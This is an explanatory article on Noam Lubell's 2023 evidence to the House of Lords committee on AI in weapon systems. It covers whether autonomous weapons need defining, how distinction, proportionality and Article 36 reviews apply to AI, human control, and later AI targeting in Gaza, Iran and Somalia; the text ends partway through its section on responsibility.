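# Noam Lubell's 2023 evidence to the House of Lords on AI weapons and the law of armed conflict

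## Who gave this evidence, to whom, and what law was at issue?

Noam Lubell, a professor of the international law of armed conflict at the University of Essex, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence in weapons on 23 March 2023. He argued that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, already contains the basic rules for such weapons. He doubted that lawmakers should begin by defining "autonomous weapon systems", broadly weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He thought detailed guidance on applying the existing rules was urgently needed, and that a new treaty would be unlikely to provide it.

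### The inquiry and its first public session

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, appoints a few temporary committees each year, each to examine one subject and then disband. It established one of these, the AI in Weapon Systems Committee, on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords AI weapons committee holds first evidence session*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had suggested the committee, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that itself submitted evidence. The chair, Lord Lisvane, was a crossbencher (a peer outside the party groups) and a former Clerk of the House of Commons.

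In PoliticsHome's *We are calling for evidence*, the committee invited experts and non-experts to submit written evidence by 10 April. According to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023), the inquiry ran from 1 February to 23 November, and the committee published its report, "Proceed with Caution", on 1 December. Lubell was one of the early contributors to the inquiry, which heard oral evidence from 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions.

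The 13 members had a good deal of experience in defence and arms control. Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, declared interests in several companies that use AI in defence and security products. Lord Browne was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. Drone Wars UK considered the membership narrow, drawn wholly from the country's political and military establishment.

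Ten members attended the session of 23 March, the committee's first in public. *Corrected oral evidence* (House of Lords, 2023) records their 14 numbered questions. Two other lawyers gave evidence with Lubell. Georgia Hinds, who joined by video link, was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC promotes international humanitarian law (IHL) and had already called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Daragh Murray was a senior lecturer at Queen Mary University of London.

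Lord Lisvane first asked how to define an autonomous weapon system and why the definition matters. The peers then asked whether a machine might make better choices than a soldier, what limits the law should set, whether Russia would respect them, and who would be responsible when a weapon failed. Lord Grocott, tired of hypotheticals, asked for specific examples of autonomous weapons improving compliance with the law, but Hinds could offer none that fitted the ICRC's definition.

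Murray agreed with Lubell on most points, while Hinds disagreed with both about definitions and the need for new law. Murray's agreement is not independent support for Lubell's views, because Lubell had supervised his doctorate, which Essex awarded in 2014. In 2018 they also published an article with the American lawyer Ashley Deeks on machine learning and states' decisions to use force, which Lubell mentioned to the peers. Since at least then, both have worried about the use of AI in intelligence analysis, which happens well before anyone fires a weapon.

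In response to that worry, Lord Browne told the witnesses that the committee had "got the message" about looking beyond autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly reported that the peers would widen their inquiry to the use of AI throughout the military.

### Lubell's background

Lubell has worked with universities, humanitarian bodies and armed forces. From 2013 to 2019 he held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law (IHL) at the Geneva Academy, according to the University of Essex's *Professor Noam Lubell*. He also co-led a five-year project with the ICRC that produced guidelines, published in 2019, on how states should investigate violations of IHL. His evidence on accountability reflects this background, as it started from the duty to investigate. He disagreed with the ICRC over new law, despite having worked closely with it.

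Lubell lectured to the British Army's legal branch on cyber war and AI between 2018 and 2020. He is a Senior Research Fellow at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where he studies the legal aspects of new military technologies. The laboratory is an American research centre that does much of its work for the US military. In 2025 it gave him a grant to study the role of legal considerations when armed forces use AI-enabled systems in operations.

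The grant came two years after the hearing, so it cannot have influenced his evidence. Its subject is close to the gap he had described to the peers between general legal statements and what people do in operations. Readers may still want to know that a defence laboratory has since funded him, and that he has worked with human rights and humanitarian organisations for about thirty years. In April 2026 he became Essex's Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research.

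### The rules at issue

Most of the law the witnesses discussed is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United Kingdom is a party to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. None of the rules below mentions AI, but they apply to an attack whatever the weapon, which is why Lubell could say that the law was already there.

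**Distinction** (Article 48, with Articles 51 and 52) allows a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and not at civilians or civilian objects. An air force may bomb an ammunition depot, for example, but not the block of flats across the road.

Some cases are harder because an object's status can change. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test almost by definition, but a school meets it only in certain conditions, such as when an enemy unit is firing from the roof. People's status can also change, and a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. Recognising a uniform or the outline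 of a vehicle is therefore only part of determining whether a target is lawful.

**Proportionality** applies once the target is lawful. The ICRC locates the rule in Article 51(5)(b) and in customary law. The rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander who expects that killing one sniper will bring down an occupied apartment building must look for another way.

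The treaty sets no ratio of civilian deaths to military gain, and Hinds told the peers that the assessment is "not a numbers game". It depends on what was expected before the attack. If a commander weighed the available information in good faith, and a reasonable commander would have decided the same, the attack can be lawful even if it kills far more civilians than anyone expected. Likewise, a reckless attack does not become lawful because the street happened to be empty. Compliance depends on how someone reached the decision, so a good result from a machine does not settle whether its user complied.

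The rule on **precautions in attack** (Article 57) requires the people who plan an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians. A squadron with orders to destroy a bridge might wait until night, when few civilians cross it. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

Part of Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) relies on those words, among others, to argue that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, even where machines do some of the technical tasks. Lubell's view was compatible with this. He described the systems as tools that execute functions, and disliked even the word "delegate".

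**Article 36 reviews** happen long before any attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, before an army buys a loitering munition (an explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target), government lawyers should examine what it can recognise and where troops could lawfully use it.

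Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result. Reviewing software is harder because a system that changes after approval may need another review, and the treaty does not specify when.

The reviewers have to consider both weapons that are unlawful in every use, because they are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and the far larger number that are lawful in some settings and unlawful in others. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, may be acceptable over open sea but not beside a busy civilian airport. Lubell's case depends heavily on the second group, because a short general text can ban a weapon outright but can hardly list every setting in which a permitted one becomes unlawful.

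### Where the international talks stood

The main forum for negotiation was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. One protocol prohibits blinding lasers, and another restricts mines and booby traps. The parties work by consensus, so a handful of governments can hold up a text that most others want.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then created a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that accountability cannot pass to machines. They made little progress after that, and in 2021 the group failed to adopt a substantive report. The Stockholm International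 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put much of the blame on Russia, with India and Cuba also prominent among the objectors.

The group met again in Geneva from 6 to 10 March 2023, less than two weeks before Lubell gave evidence, to consider ten proposals from the previous year and five new ones. In *Closing Remarks of the Chair*, the Brazilian ambassador Flavio Soares Damico (2023) counted 57 speakers on how to characterise the weapons and only 20 on responsibility and accountability. He reported that everyone accepted that IHL applied, but it remained open whether existing IHL was sufficient. He thought that consensus on even a working definition would be hard to reach.

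Many delegations favoured a two-tier approach, which would prohibit systems that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest by limiting their targets, duration and area of operation and requiring human supervision. Others feared that this would stigmatise new technology. Legal reviews looked more promising, and Damico echoed a delegate's description of them as possible "low-hanging fruit". But states had not settled whether each government should review weapons in its own way or follow common international standards.

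The United Kingdom had joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States in proposing the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The six governments translated distinction, proportionality and precautions into measures such as rigorous testing, limits on where and how long a system operates, and training for its operators. They stated that the articles created no new legal obligations. Lubell had this text in mind when he told the peers that a treaty would probably use similarly general language.

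Hinds, who had attended the March meeting, told the committee that a majority of states there supported going further, with a legally binding instrument. In *Taking on the War-Builders*, a report for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Ray Acheson (2023) accused heavily militarised states and some of their allies of blocking one. The campaign group Article 36 had partly given up on the forum, and in *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* it judged the week useful mainly for what states might do in other places.

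Lubell told the Lords that existing law applied, which no government in the talks disputed. The governments disagreed about what followed from that. SIPRI (2023) observed in the same month that how to interpret and apply the rules remained in some respects "unclear or disputed".

### British policy at the time

The UK Ministry of Defence had set out the government's position in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry declined to rule out AI in weapons, but insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It also said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapon systems and did not intend to develop them.

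Under this policy, human involvement could mean supervising a system in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the defences might have to open fire faster than any human could react. The policy was to decide case by case how much control a system required.

The ministry committed itself to distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality, and to an Article 36 review of every new weapon. It did not list precautions in attack, though that duty also binds British forces. It named the CCW expert group as its primary avenue for international discussion and preferred to build "norms of use and positive obligations" there. It expected agreement on technical definitions of autonomy to be difficult, and had no operational definition of its own. In its call for evidence, the Lords committee described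 British policy as "somewhat sparse".

Lord Houghton suggested at the hearing that this policy already met the witnesses' concerns. Lubell agreed that its direction was "entirely reasonable" for a country with an active military and a public commitment to IHL. He had spoken to plenty of people inside the system who wanted to spell out what human involvement meant for a particular sensor, commander or swarm of drones, but he was not convinced that enough of that work was being done.

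## Should the law start from a definition of autonomous weapons?

When Lord Lisvane asked for a definition of autonomous weapons, Lubell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that he was not entirely convinced it needed one for these debates. Plenty of definitions already existed, and allied states sometimes used different ones, which he saw as part of the problem. He gave four reasons for not rushing to add another.

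### Lubell's four reasons

Lubell argued that it is very hard to define autonomous weapons without including weapons already in service. One of his examples was radar-homing missiles, which have been in use since the 1980s and would fit many of the definitions circulating in 2023, whether or not the drafters had them in mind.

He also thought the definitions stressed autonomy when the concern was AI. A land mine has no intelligence but goes off without anyone's decision, which Lubell called "dumb autonomy". An AI system under human supervision may not count as autonomous, yet it can raise all the problems the committee wanted to discuss.

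Autonomy also belongs to particular functions, not to a whole system. In Murray's example, AI might identify a target from intelligence data and pass it on, and an ordinary fighter jet would then carry out the attack. Nobody would call the jet an autonomous weapon, and the only autonomous step would have taken place well before the pilot became involved.

Lastly, the technology changes so fast that new systems would soon fall outside any fixed definition. This slightly conflicts with the point about old missiles, because drafters who broaden a definition to keep up with new technology will usually cover more old weapons too.

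Lubell recalled that Britain and the United States had once described the same systems differently. One said it used them under human supervision, while the other denied having any. Britain's definition at the time may explain this. According to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*, the UK called systems autonomous only if they were "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which the campaign group considered science fiction. An earlier Lords committee on AI complained in 2018 that this definition limited Britain's part in international talks. The episode supports Lubell's point about confusion, but a better definition might have resolved it.

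When the Bishop of Coventry asked whether lawmakers needed an agreed definition, Lubell conceded that anyone creating a legal instrument for a category of weapons would "absolutely have to define them". His objection to starting from a definition therefore applies only to people who are not seeking such an instrument. He preferred to clarify what existing law requires, including how much human supervision, and to apply the answer to every weapon, with or without AI.

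### The case for having a definition

Hinds gave the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, a system that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates it, the weapon triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

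A mine fits this description, as Hinds readily accepted. The soldier who lays it cannot know who or what will set it off. Air defences on warships and the systems that protect tanks from incoming fire also fit. Lubell had mentioned the mine to show that autonomy was the wrong test, but Hinds took it to show that a weapon can raise the legal problem without complex technology.

She did not mind the definition covering existing weapons, because meeting it would not make a weapon unlawful. The ICRC wanted to prohibit only certain types within the category and regulate the rest. The definition also mentions no particular technology, so new software would not make it obsolete. These are good answers to Lubell's points about old missiles and the pace of change.

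It answers his other two reasons less well. Lord Fairfax asked about a case in which AI recommends a target and a human decides whether to accept. Under Hinds's definition, this is decision support rather than an autonomous weapon, because a person still makes the choice. She thought the two raised fundamentally different legal issues. Lubell wondered whether the person would automatically trust the machine.

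Lord Browne's objection was more practical. He said that NATO, the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all had definitions, and that legislators had to start somewhere. Lubell replied that these bodies did not share a starting point, and suggested that the committee begin with AI in the targeting cycle and in military operations.

At a later session, on 29 June, Christian Enemark, professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that Britain appeared to be "a bit of an international outlier" on the definition. He thought the government was more comfortable talking about "AI-enabled weapons systems", but that its allies were gradually weakening its resistance. In May, Britain had put its name to a revised version of the draft articles, whose heavily hedged preface used language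 similar to that of the American and ICRC definitions.

Laura Nolan, a software engineer who worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, doubted that "AI" was a firmer basis for policy than "autonomy". Techniques that counted as AI when she was a student had since become routine. She also retold a story from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, which suggests that autonomy can be dangerous without AI. A navy pilot fired a dummy missile in an exercise, and a simple automatic system detected that the tube was obstructed, switched to another, and launched a live missile.

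Nolan's objection counts against Lubell's claim that AI matters more than autonomy. It is a weaker objection to his proposal, because rules that apply to every weapon don't have to define what counts as AI. But such rules would give Lord Browne little help in deciding what a law or an inquiry should cover.

Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge who also worked with the campaign, questioned whether the definition had to come first. She said that treaty negotiations almost never begin with one and that states usually settle the wording as they negotiate. If she is right, Lubell's concession means only that a treaty must define its subject by the time negotiations end.

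### AI before the weapon

Lubell's alternative depends on what happens earlier in the targeting cycle. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* divides an attack into six stages: data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment afterwards. In its fictional example, software scans satellite images for changes and flags twelve unusual sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The ICRC's definition applies to weapons that perform selection and strike. Lubell was more worried about identification, because a mistake made there can be presented to the commander as an established fact.

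He feared in particular that armies would repeat the problems of bias already seen with AI in law enforcement. He did not explain how this would happen, but one obvious way is through past data. If police have watched one district more closely than others, their records will make it look more criminal, and software trained on those records will learn the same pattern. Military intelligence files could be skewed in a similar way.

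*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) gave a fuller account of how AI could distort a decision to go to war. That decision falls under the *jus ad bellum*, the separate body of law on when states may use force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) believed their joint project was the first on the question.

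A government that fears an attack might use software to estimate how likely the attack is, how much damage it would suffer by waiting, and how much it would cause by striking first unnecessarily. Such software would have few examples to learn from, because the world has recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945. It would also have to distinguish real preparations for an attack from bluff. Programmers might build in their own state's preconceptions about a rival.

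Deeks and colleagues described a "cascade effect", in which a small bias in one recommendation feeds into a second and then skews a third. A president or prime minister may still make the final decision, but from options that software has already narrowed. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement, makes this worse. An official may be especially reluctant to overrule a warning of war because of what would follow if it were correct.

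They suggested that the software should show the evidence behind its forecasts. Leaders may defer to a bare estimate that an attack is 90% likely, but they can question a forecast that cites troop movements and weapons stockpiles. No definition of an autonomous weapon would cover this kind of software, which may have no connection to a weapon. Lubell told the peers that they were debating attacks involving perhaps 50 people while hardly anyone was discussing the use of AI in deciding whether to go to war.

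### What happened in Gaza, Iran and Somalia

About a year after the hearing, reports from Gaza described AI being used at the stage that worried him. Israel used one system, Gospel, to identify infrastructure and another, Lavender, to identify suspected militants from their social networks and communications, according to BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems*. Vision of Humanity, a peace research website, reported that analysts assessed the results and passed the targets they approved to a more senior intelligence officer, who could confirm the strike. In Hansard (2024), peers cited press reports of 37,000 potential targets and 20 seconds' consideration for each.

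If these accounts are right, people approved the strikes and neither system was an autonomous weapon in Hinds's sense. A treaty limited to such weapons would not have covered either system, though existing IHL did. This gap is the best support for Lubell's view that the usual definitions leave out something important.

Events in Iran in 2026 raised the same issue. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reported the coalition's statement that AI tools had enabled US strikes on nearly 2,000 targets in 48 hours. One American strike hit a school in Minab. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike*, internal US investigations suggested that the school was mistaken for a military base because of outdated data. The investigators blamed human error rather than the technology.

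The investigators' distinction may be too simple. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepted that AI may not have produced the faulty intelligence, but argued that AI carried the error into operations faster and left less opportunity to check it. The original error still came from old information, not the kind of bias Lubell had described in policing.

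There is less evidence of that bias in military systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warned that decision-support systems can reproduce and amplify discrimination, often in ways that are hard to detect. That is a reason to look for it and not to take much comfort from a lack of proven cases. Complaints about speed are better documented. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), written for the Norwegian Refugee Council, found that AI can generate targets faster than people can properly check them.

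The same publication noted reports that at least one drone with onboard AI had apparently selected a target without human oversight. Hinds's category was therefore relevant in its own right, even if it also distracted from the software used earlier in the process.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, though supporters of military AI often say that it will. Civilian harm rose after AI targeting was introduced, but the timing alone cannot show that AI was the cause.

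Researchers have since taken positions closer to Lubell's. SIPRI (2025) compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems for targeting, including their legal issues and the risk of unintended harm. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo urged regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, much as Lubell had urged the peers.

### The committee's definitions and the government's refusal

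Lubell also supported his argument by pointing out that the committee's name referred to artificial intelligence in weapon systems, not autonomous weapons. He hoped someone had chosen it for a reason. Lord Lisvane called this "advice very well taken". The committee's December 2023 report still recommended definitions of autonomous weapons. In paragraph 53, the committee saw "no good reason" why the UK could not follow other states in adopting a flexible definition that did not depend on particular technology.

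Paragraph 54 proposed two definitions. A "fully" autonomous system, once activated, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous system has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", including identification and classification.

The second definition partly addresses Lubell's point that autonomy is a property of functions. But it still describes weapon systems, so it is unclear whether it would cover a separate program that only supplies names to an analyst. The first definition may cover old equipment, as Lubell had predicted. Lord Hamilton told the House that Phalanx, a gun system on Royal Navy ships, can identify incoming targets and open fire automatically. Whether Phalanx counts as "fully" autonomous may depend on whether shooting down a missile is "lethal force".

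Baroness Hodgson, another committee member, said the committee had confined itself to lethal weapon systems because it had limited time to report. Modern conflict includes interference with a country's economy and infrastructure, she said, which raises the question of what a weapon is.

The government rejected both definitions in February 2024. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) said that campaigners and others tended to treat any official definition as the first step towards a treaty banning certain systems. It did not accuse the committee of intending such a step, but called it a threat to British defence interests, particularly with Russia at war in Ukraine. It also said that a ban might cover a system that had the potential to act autonomously, even if its users had prevented it from doing so.

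Lubell wanted to avoid a definition so that lawmakers would look at more uses of AI, while the government wanted to avoid one to protect its freedom to develop weapons. Their reasons had overlapped earlier, when the Ministry of Defence also warned, in evidence quoted in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), that a narrow definition "could become quickly outdated". The fear that a definition could lead to a ban has some basis, since a treaty banning a type of weapon must eventually define it. But adopting a definition does not commit a government to a ban. The ICRC's definition, for example, covers ship defences that the ICRC proposes only to regulate.

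The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Lord Lisvane said he was not convinced by the ministry and still believed in a "future-proofed" definition. He had told Naval Technology that states would also need to agree how to amend it if something wholly unforeseen appeared.

Lord Browne devoted his speech to the question of definition. He said that making policy without even a provisional definition was like making a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". He recalled a warning from another witness, Professor Taddeo, that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons without calling them that. Lord Clement-Jones said that Britain's lack of a definition allowed its government to say that it had no fully autonomous systems.

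Earl Attlee, who had not served on the committee, was "relaxed" about the ministry's reluctance to adopt a definition. He said a definition might exclude developments that nobody had anticipated, a point close to Lubell's argument about a fast-moving field. Baroness Anderson, for the Labour opposition, asked whether an agreed framework could be used instead, but the minister would not change position on the definition.

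## Can AI-enabled weapons be used lawfully, and who answers when they fail?

With or without an agreed definition, a commander has to know whether they can lawfully use a particular weapon against a particular target. Lubell thought people often made this harder by mixing up what the technology can do, what the law allows and what is ethical.

### Technology, law and ethics

His main example was proportionality. Lubell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that armed forces already used software to estimate the civilian harm from an attack, but that people still had to weigh that harm against the military advantage because no AI system could do it. He called this a technological problem, not a legal one. If a machine cannot do the weighing, using it for that purpose is already unlawful, though other uses may be lawful.

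He took the same view of weapons that target people. He said the systems of 2023 could not recognise hostile intent, and most could not tell a short soldier with a real gun from a child with a toy, or a sniper ready to fire from a wounded soldier slumped over a rifle. An army that sent out such a weapon to attack anyone holding a gun would breach the rule of distinction, but Lubell was not sure that this required a new law.

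On this reasoning, the lawful uses of a machine expand as the technology improves. Lubell qualified his claims with "yet" and "for the time being", and his examples are now a poor guide to what software can recognise. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) described AI as already part of everyday targeting and intelligence work, and noted that its supporters promise more accurate operations and better compliance with IHL. There is less evidence that civilians have benefited, and Shabibi found no such evidence in Somalia. Even perfect accuracy in telling a toy from a rifle would not determine whether an attack was excessive.

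Hinds did not think better technology would settle the matter. She said that IHL places some duties on people, and that the reasoning behind a proportionality judgement "cannot be outsourced". She also thought algorithms were bad at judging context and coping with rapid change.

Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI supported her on the first point. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee a week later that the law binds states and the people who act for them, rather than weapons. He said legal advisers fairly widely shared the view that those people must ultimately make the decisions on distinction and proportionality. Enemark went further, arguing that only humans could make such judgements. Lord Houghton replied that some people believe a silicon chip can do anything a human can.

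Nolan's doubts were more practical. She told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a weapon in the field could not determine the military value of an attack, which depends on the wider strategy as well as on what its sensors detect. This is a strong objection to leaving the judgement to a drone, but a weaker one to leaving it to software at headquarters, which might have access to the commander's plans.

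Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that AI's predictability was inherently limited and that better knowledge of the systems would not change this. Some models are hard to predict because of how they work. Any model may also encounter conditions its designers did not foresee, or an enemy may manipulate it.

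She did not conclude that every use was unlawful. She thought the risk of indiscriminate harm might be low in submarine warfare, whereas a city contains far more that could affect a machine's behaviour. If she is right, Lubell was too hopeful in implying that engineers might eventually solve the problem. But his legal argument still holds, because it is unlawful to use a machine in cities as long as it is unpredictable there.

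In practice, Lubell and Hinds both left the weighing to a person. They would differ over a future machine whose judgements matched those of good commanders, because Hinds's argument gives a clear reason to forbid it and Lubell's does not. The wording of Article 57 favours Hinds, although Lubell could reply that a person who uses such a tool still makes the decision.

Lubell accepted that the ethical questions were "huge" and could be a valid reason for new law, but denied that they revealed a gap in existing law. Hinds said ethics often drives the development of IHL, and that no technical improvement would restore human agency to a decision to kill.

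Lubell also wanted people to discuss the ethics of military AI alongside self-driving cars and healthcare, where AI would also perform life-and-death functions. Lord Browne thought defence was different because it trains people to use lethal force. The comparison with cars does overlook the fact that their designers aim to avoid deaths.

### Does greater accuracy save civilians?

Murray told the peers that AI does not suffer from fatigue, adrenaline or a desire for revenge, and might do better than people at some tasks. Hinds objected that this argument lacked evidence and that it compared a bad human decision with a hypothetically good machine result.

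Lubell accepted that accuracy could help civilians, and said precision weapons had reduced the harm from some strikes. But they had also made other strikes lawful that would previously have caused too much civilian harm. People near those targets would have been safer if the attacker had only had a cruder weapon, because the strike would have been unlawful.

Suppose, for example, that an old weapon would kill ten civilians in a typical strike and a new one would kill two. Some targets are important enough that a strike would be lawful with either weapon, and using the new one saves eight lives each time. Other targets are less important, so that ten expected deaths would be excessive but two would not. The commander could not lawfully strike these targets with the old weapon, so each strike with the new one adds two civilian deaths.

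If an air force carries out A strikes on the important targets and B on the lesser ones, the new weapon saves a net 8A − 2B lives. If B is more than four times A, more civilians die than before. With 10 strikes on important targets and 50 on lesser ones, for example, the new weapon spares 80 people but kills 100 who would otherwise have lived.

Commanders cannot do this sum so exactly, because the law sets no numerical ratio. The sum also leaves out any civilians who benefit from destroying a lesser target, such as a rocket launcher that would have fired on a town. But it shows how total deaths can rise even if every strike is lawful, since the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. The danger is greater if AI also finds more targets.

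Hinds questioned whether autonomy would improve accuracy. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, which in her view makes the weapon less precise by definition. Better aim comes from guidance such as GPS or lasers, which a remotely piloted aircraft can also have. Boulanin, reporting the views of military planners, said that autonomous weapons might be more precise than unguided artillery shells. Both could be right, because an autonomous weapon might be more precise than a shell but no more precise than a remotely piloted aircraft.

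### Reliable or predictable?

Hinds wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Lubell wondered whether predictability was the right test.

Lubell described a weapon that circles an area looking for enemy radar signals. The user does not know which radar it will attack or when, or whether it will find none and destroy itself. Lubell argued that the weapon is still reliable, though unpredictable, if it can only carry out lawful attacks and otherwise self-destructs.

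The example works well for distinction, because an enemy's military radar is a lawful target and gives off a signal that the weapon can detect. It works less well for proportionality, because the user can know that the weapon will hit a radar without knowing whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside a block of flats. The weapon could attack the type of target its designers intended and still cause excessive harm.

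Limits on time and place can provide some of the missing information. Boulanin suggested, for example, letting a weapon loiter for ten minutes instead of three hours, or putting up fences and warnings to keep civilians out of the area.

Nolan thought commanders would still struggle to comply with the draft articles that Britain co-sponsored in 2023, which expected them to anticipate the civilian harm from an attack whose exact target, time and place they might not control. She said the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as the parts of a complex system interact, and cited friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot missiles in the Gulf War. Hinds added that an enemy might deceive an autonomous weapon, which is known as spoofing.

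Lubell and Hinds may have disagreed less than it seemed, because he was describing uncertainty about where and when a weapon would strike, while she was worried about uncertainty over its effects. If the weapon's user has made sure no civilians are in the area, not knowing exactly when it will strike may do little harm.

The radar weapon is also an easy case, because it looks for one kind of signal and does not have to learn. Nolan said the Harpy, a drone of this type, does not really use AI, so Lubell's example is little help in judging systems that do.

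### What counts as human control?

The committee wanted the government to ensure human control at every stage of a system's life, from design to deployment, but admitted that the right amount of control was hard to define. UK Parliament summarised the relevant factors, including how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operators are trained, and where and how long it operates.

The UK Government replied that it was already committed to meaningful human control, which it would achieve through context-appropriate human involvement. In its view, this involvement includes every point at which qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system, so testing the software counts as well as approving a strike.

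Computer Weekly reported that in the Lords debate of April 2024 the defence minister, Lord Minto, promised "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control". He inferred control from involvement, but a person can be involved without having much control.

Nolan had told the peers that humans are extremely bad at supervising machines, especially machines that are usually right, because the work is boring. She had recently put a bug into her own code by accepting a bad suggestion from ChatGPT, even though she was familiar with automation bias.

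The committee recommended training that would give operators the confidence and ability to override a system. The government agreed, though it thought operators would need less technical knowledge than engineers. It said it was exploring licences and regular recertification for military AI operators. Training may help, but Nolan said researchers did not know how to eliminate automation bias.

Yasmin Afina of Chatham House described one company's targeting software, which tries to make operators stop and think by displaying a pop-up that freezes all decisions until someone confirms whether the target is lawful. This pause is useful only if the operator has the time and information to disagree. Operators may also click through it out of habit, as people do with a website's terms and conditions.

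Lubell told the peers that British and American researchers were working on brain-computer interfaces, which could leave a human "physically plugged into the system". He asked whether that would be enough. He and Katya Al-Khateeb had already examined military uses of these interfaces under the law of armed conflict in *Cyborg Soldiers* (2022). *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) later considered a future in which soldiers direct weapons through a neural implant.

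If data flow in both directions, the computer can also send information to the soldier's brain. The ICRC's *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025) cited Lubell and Al-Khateeb's point that this could combine AI with human capacities. At best, soldiers would understand their surroundings better and spare more civilians. But surgical implants might make soldiers look like components of a weapon system, which could make their own legal protections less clear. Human control would also be harder to assess, because the AI would help form the judgement that is supposed to check it.

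### Reviewing weapons that change

Lubell asked how Article 36 reviewers should deal with software that might "change constantly afterwards, sometimes even of its own accord".

Boulanin distinguished between weapons that adapt and weapons that learn. A weapon that adapts might respond differently to bad weather or the presence of civilians because its designers programmed it to, and its users can still predict what it will do. A weapon that learns keeps changing its own parameters, which is more troubling because it may no longer behave like the version that reviewers approved. He expected armed forces to gather data during a mission, then retest the system before using it again.

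Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs said that repeated runs of the same test may give different results, and that it was unclear whether anyone had a proven method for testing such systems.

Taddeo proposed keeping a copy of the system in controlled conditions and comparing its behaviour with the deployed system's. Too large a difference would raise an alarm. She suggested this mainly to detect tampering, but it might also show reviewers when a weapon had changed, though they would still have to decide how much change was acceptable.

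Governments have not been very specific about when a change to a weapon requires a new review. Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that the US Department of Defense required one after a "substantial" change but did not explain what "substantial" meant.

In paragraph 183 of its report, the committee asked the government to show Parliament that it had an effective system for reviewing weapons that learn, including thresholds for a new review. The government accepted that its process would have to adapt, and said another review "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed a weapon. It did not set a threshold, and the term "material" is no more precise than "substantial".

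The problem extends beyond drones and missiles to cyber operations, which Lubell mentioned when he asked how to review software. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, noted a dramatic rise in AI-enabled software that can attack computer networks autonomously.

### Who is responsible?

Lubell thought people had made accountability seem more complicated than it was by treating AI weapons as agents instead of tools. He said that nobody was proposing to hold a machine accountable, and that the methods already used for other weapons could deal with most failures.

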